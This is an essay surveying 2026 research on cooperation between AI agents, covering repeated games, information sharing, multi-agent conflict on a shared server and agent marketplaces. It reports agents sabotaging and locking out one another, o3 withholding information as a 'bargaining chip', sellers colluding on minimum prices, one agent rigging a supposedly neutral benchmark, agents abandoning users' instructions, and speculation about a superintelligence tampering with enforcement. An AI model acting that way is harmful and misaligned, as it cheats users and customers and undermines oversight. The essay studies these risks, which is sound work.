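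The instructions for a ten-round game stated the number of rounds, so the last round shows what kind of cooperation each model had learned. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments.

Gemini's behaviour is close to the best a self-interested planner can do against a partner that retaliates, while Opus gives up points it could safely take. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training has made cooperation a goal in itself, but allows that Opus may simply not be reasoning about the last round when it makes this choice. If Affonso is right, this counts somewhat against Yudkowsky and Soares's doubt that training could give an AI anything like the human dislike of cheating. It wouldn't show that the trait would survive in a much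 more capable system, which was their main concern.

### Unable or unwilling?

When agents miss a win-win outcome, they may have seen it and preferred something else, or they may have failed to carry it out. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations. Ten copies of a model each held different information and needed pieces from the others to finish their own tasks. Senders lost nothing by sharing, and the instructions told every copy to maximise the group's total revenue. There was no dilemma, because no agent could gain by refusing to help.

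Yadav and colleagues compared each model's total with that of a simple program, which completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds by requesting what it needed, answering every request and submitting finished work. They then ran the experiment in two other versions. In one, software made all the requests, so the model only had to share and submit. In the other, software answered all the requests, so the model only had to ask and submit.

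| Model | Whole task | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

GPT-4.1-mini did badly in every version, so it seems to have lacked the ability. OpenAI's o3 could do the work when it received information automatically, but it shared little itself. In 39% of its private notes, it wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about neither. Across eight models, general ability had almost no relation to the result.

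Yadav and colleagues also classify o3-mini as unwilling to share, but this is less convincing. In the ordinary version of the experiment, it truthfully answered 95% of the requests it received. Its output fell from 50% to 17% only when software flooded it with requests, and more requests should not have lowered the output of an agent that was simply reluctant to share.

Giving the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the maximum. Adding three steps to the general instruction to cooperate (request what you need, send what others request, submit at once) raised output by 83%, so o3 may have failed partly because it misunderstood what helping the group required. It planned ahead by saving information to trade later, but in this setting trading could only slow everyone down.

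Groups can also fail when every member wants the same thing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts they all know favour the wrong option, and each agent also knows a fact that the others don't. Groups of Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model than the others tested, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The groups that chose wrongly had all the information they needed but didn't combine it, even though no agent had a motive to hide anything.

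### Looking back instead of ahead

Remembering more of a relationship's history can damage the relationship. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. They told the models to aim for the highest long-term total and varied how many past rounds the models could see.

In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it was given a history of two past rounds and 21% when it was given 80. Liu and colleagues report that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, while cooperation stayed above 95% in the other ten. Some of the declines were small, such as Mistral-7B's in the trust game, from 38% with two rounds of history to 35% with 80.

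The content of the history mattered more than its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation, the models cooperated much more. With the real history, one early defection could stay in view for 80 rounds and prompt retaliation, which added more defections to the record.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning usually made the decline worse. In one game, with 80 rounds of history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time when it gave only its choice, but only 7% of the time when it reasoned first. Its reasoning could focus on past defections, which made another defection easier to justify.

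Reasoning about the future had the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term results in the public goods game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation in that game rose from 50% to almost 100%. It also rose from 35% to 100% in the trust game and from 17% to 96% in the traveller's dilemma, neither of which was in the training examples.

This is the most direct evidence that foresight itself can help language models cooperate, since the added reasoning was about long-term consequences. But 98% of the training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to cooperate as well as to look ahead. A better test would also include a game in which looking ahead favours defection, such as one with a known last round, because a model that had only learned to cooperate would still cooperate there.

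### Three agents and one server

Players in most of these games choose from a short list of moves. In August 2026 Anthropic described a test with far fewer restrictions. Three copies of a model worked on the same server, each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. Only one version could run, so the tasks were incompatible, and no agent knew at first that the others were there. Each run lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs per model.

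With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent shutting out the others or never reached a settlement, but 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. The Mythos 5 agents typically explained their conflicting instructions, undid the damage they had done and asked a human to decide.

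In some runs that ended in a truce, with both Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force and later restored the others' access. Anthropic observes that more capable models could take forceful action more quickly, and concludes that skill at carrying out a task doesn't by itself make a model better at getting along with others.

Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model can "foresee how others will react" and use this to decide what to do. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals and kept escalating. This fits the idea that modelling others helps planners escape a destructive contest. But Mythos 5 was also trained differently from the older models and may be more willing to stop and ask a person, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

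The truces may also have happened partly because the agents were copies of one model and had equal access to the server. An agent that could have kept the others out permanently might have had less reason to make peace.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents eventually agreed to test which language gave the fastest program and to let the winner keep the server. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but were likely to favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. This was better than fighting indefinitely, but the agent that best foresaw the test's result also got to shape it, and two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for.

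Being alike can also make agents fail together. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where they could talk, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. Copies of a program have a good reason to cooperate with each other, but they have to notice it. In another test, agents sharing a system with limited capacity sent it requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

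### Sellers who agree and buyers who don't notice

Agents sometimes cooperate well at other people's expense. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where they all bought a product at the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they were given a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

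When Anthropic removed the private channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The agreed minimum prices are clearer evidence of collusion than the matching, because fierce competition would also bring identical sellers to the same price, close to what they pay for the product. Like Dawkins's garage owners, these agents avoided mutual defection as sellers, which would have meant higher prices for any customers.

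Trade between agents of unequal ability raises a different problem. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bought and sold real belongings, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, for the people they represented. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The participants were enthusiastic, and some said they would pay for such a service.

Anthropic also ran a comparison that it didn't tell participants about at first. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, the company ran four parallel markets. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everybody. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. People with Opus got better results, and those with Haiku didn't notice that they had done worse.

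A deal like this can still be a win-win. Suppose a seller would accept $20 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $40. Any price in between benefits both, and a better negotiator only changes how they share the $20 gain. If the price drops from $30 to $23, the seller's gain drops from $10 to $3. The seller is still better off than with no deal, and may never learn that $30 was possible. A much larger gap in ability could leave the weaker side with almost nothing from each trade, even though every trade still benefited both sides.

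### How much applies to a superintelligence

Tewolde and colleagues, like Ng and Shen, told their agents to pursue only their own gain, so their results show what capable models do when given selfish goals, but not what goals a superintelligence would have. Yadav and colleagues gave their agents a shared goal, and several models still failed to help. So telling a system to benefit everyone is not enough to make it do so, at least at the level of ability they tested.

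Small changes in a game can also reverse a model's behaviour. In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost every time when it could see at least one past round. In Affonso's games, the same model cooperated 14% of the time after its partner cooperated and 22% after its partner defected. Liu and colleagues told the model to seek the highest long-term total and said another round was very likely, while Affonso's games had a known end. A cooperation rate measured in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave in an unfamiliar one.

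The prisoner's dilemma and public goods games are common in the text that models learn from. In Tewolde and colleagues' tests, the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps partly because they already knew it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried to rule out one effect of familiarity by changing the rules of their game and retelling it as a story. The two models they rechecked behaved much as before, one cooperating and the other defecting. The wording alone is therefore less likely to have produced the results, but the test doesn't show how the models would handle a situation that nobody has written about.

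The agents played almost entirely for points, and even the real goods in Project Deal were cheap. In most of the games, no player could permanently disable another, grow stronger between rounds or escape punishment for good. The experiments therefore barely test preventive attack or a treacherous turn, where foresight is most dangerous. Anthropic's server test comes closest, because agents could shut out their rivals, and some did.

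Developers have since released stronger models than any of these. Cooperation has not risen or fallen steadily with ability, which makes the results harder to project forward. Mythos 5 reached more truces than older Claude models, while o3 shared less than the weaker o3-mini. If developers' choices in training explain most of these differences, as Affonso's comparison suggests, a superintelligence's willingness to cooperate will also depend heavily on its training.

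The effect of rules on selfish players is more likely to carry over to a superintelligence, because it depends less on a model's habits. An agent that reliably maximises its own points should defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and cooperate under a contract that makes defection unprofitable, however intelligent it is. But the models Tewolde and colleagues tested could not tamper with the software that enforced their contracts. A superintelligence might be able to, and would then weigh keeping a contract against breaking the system that enforces it.
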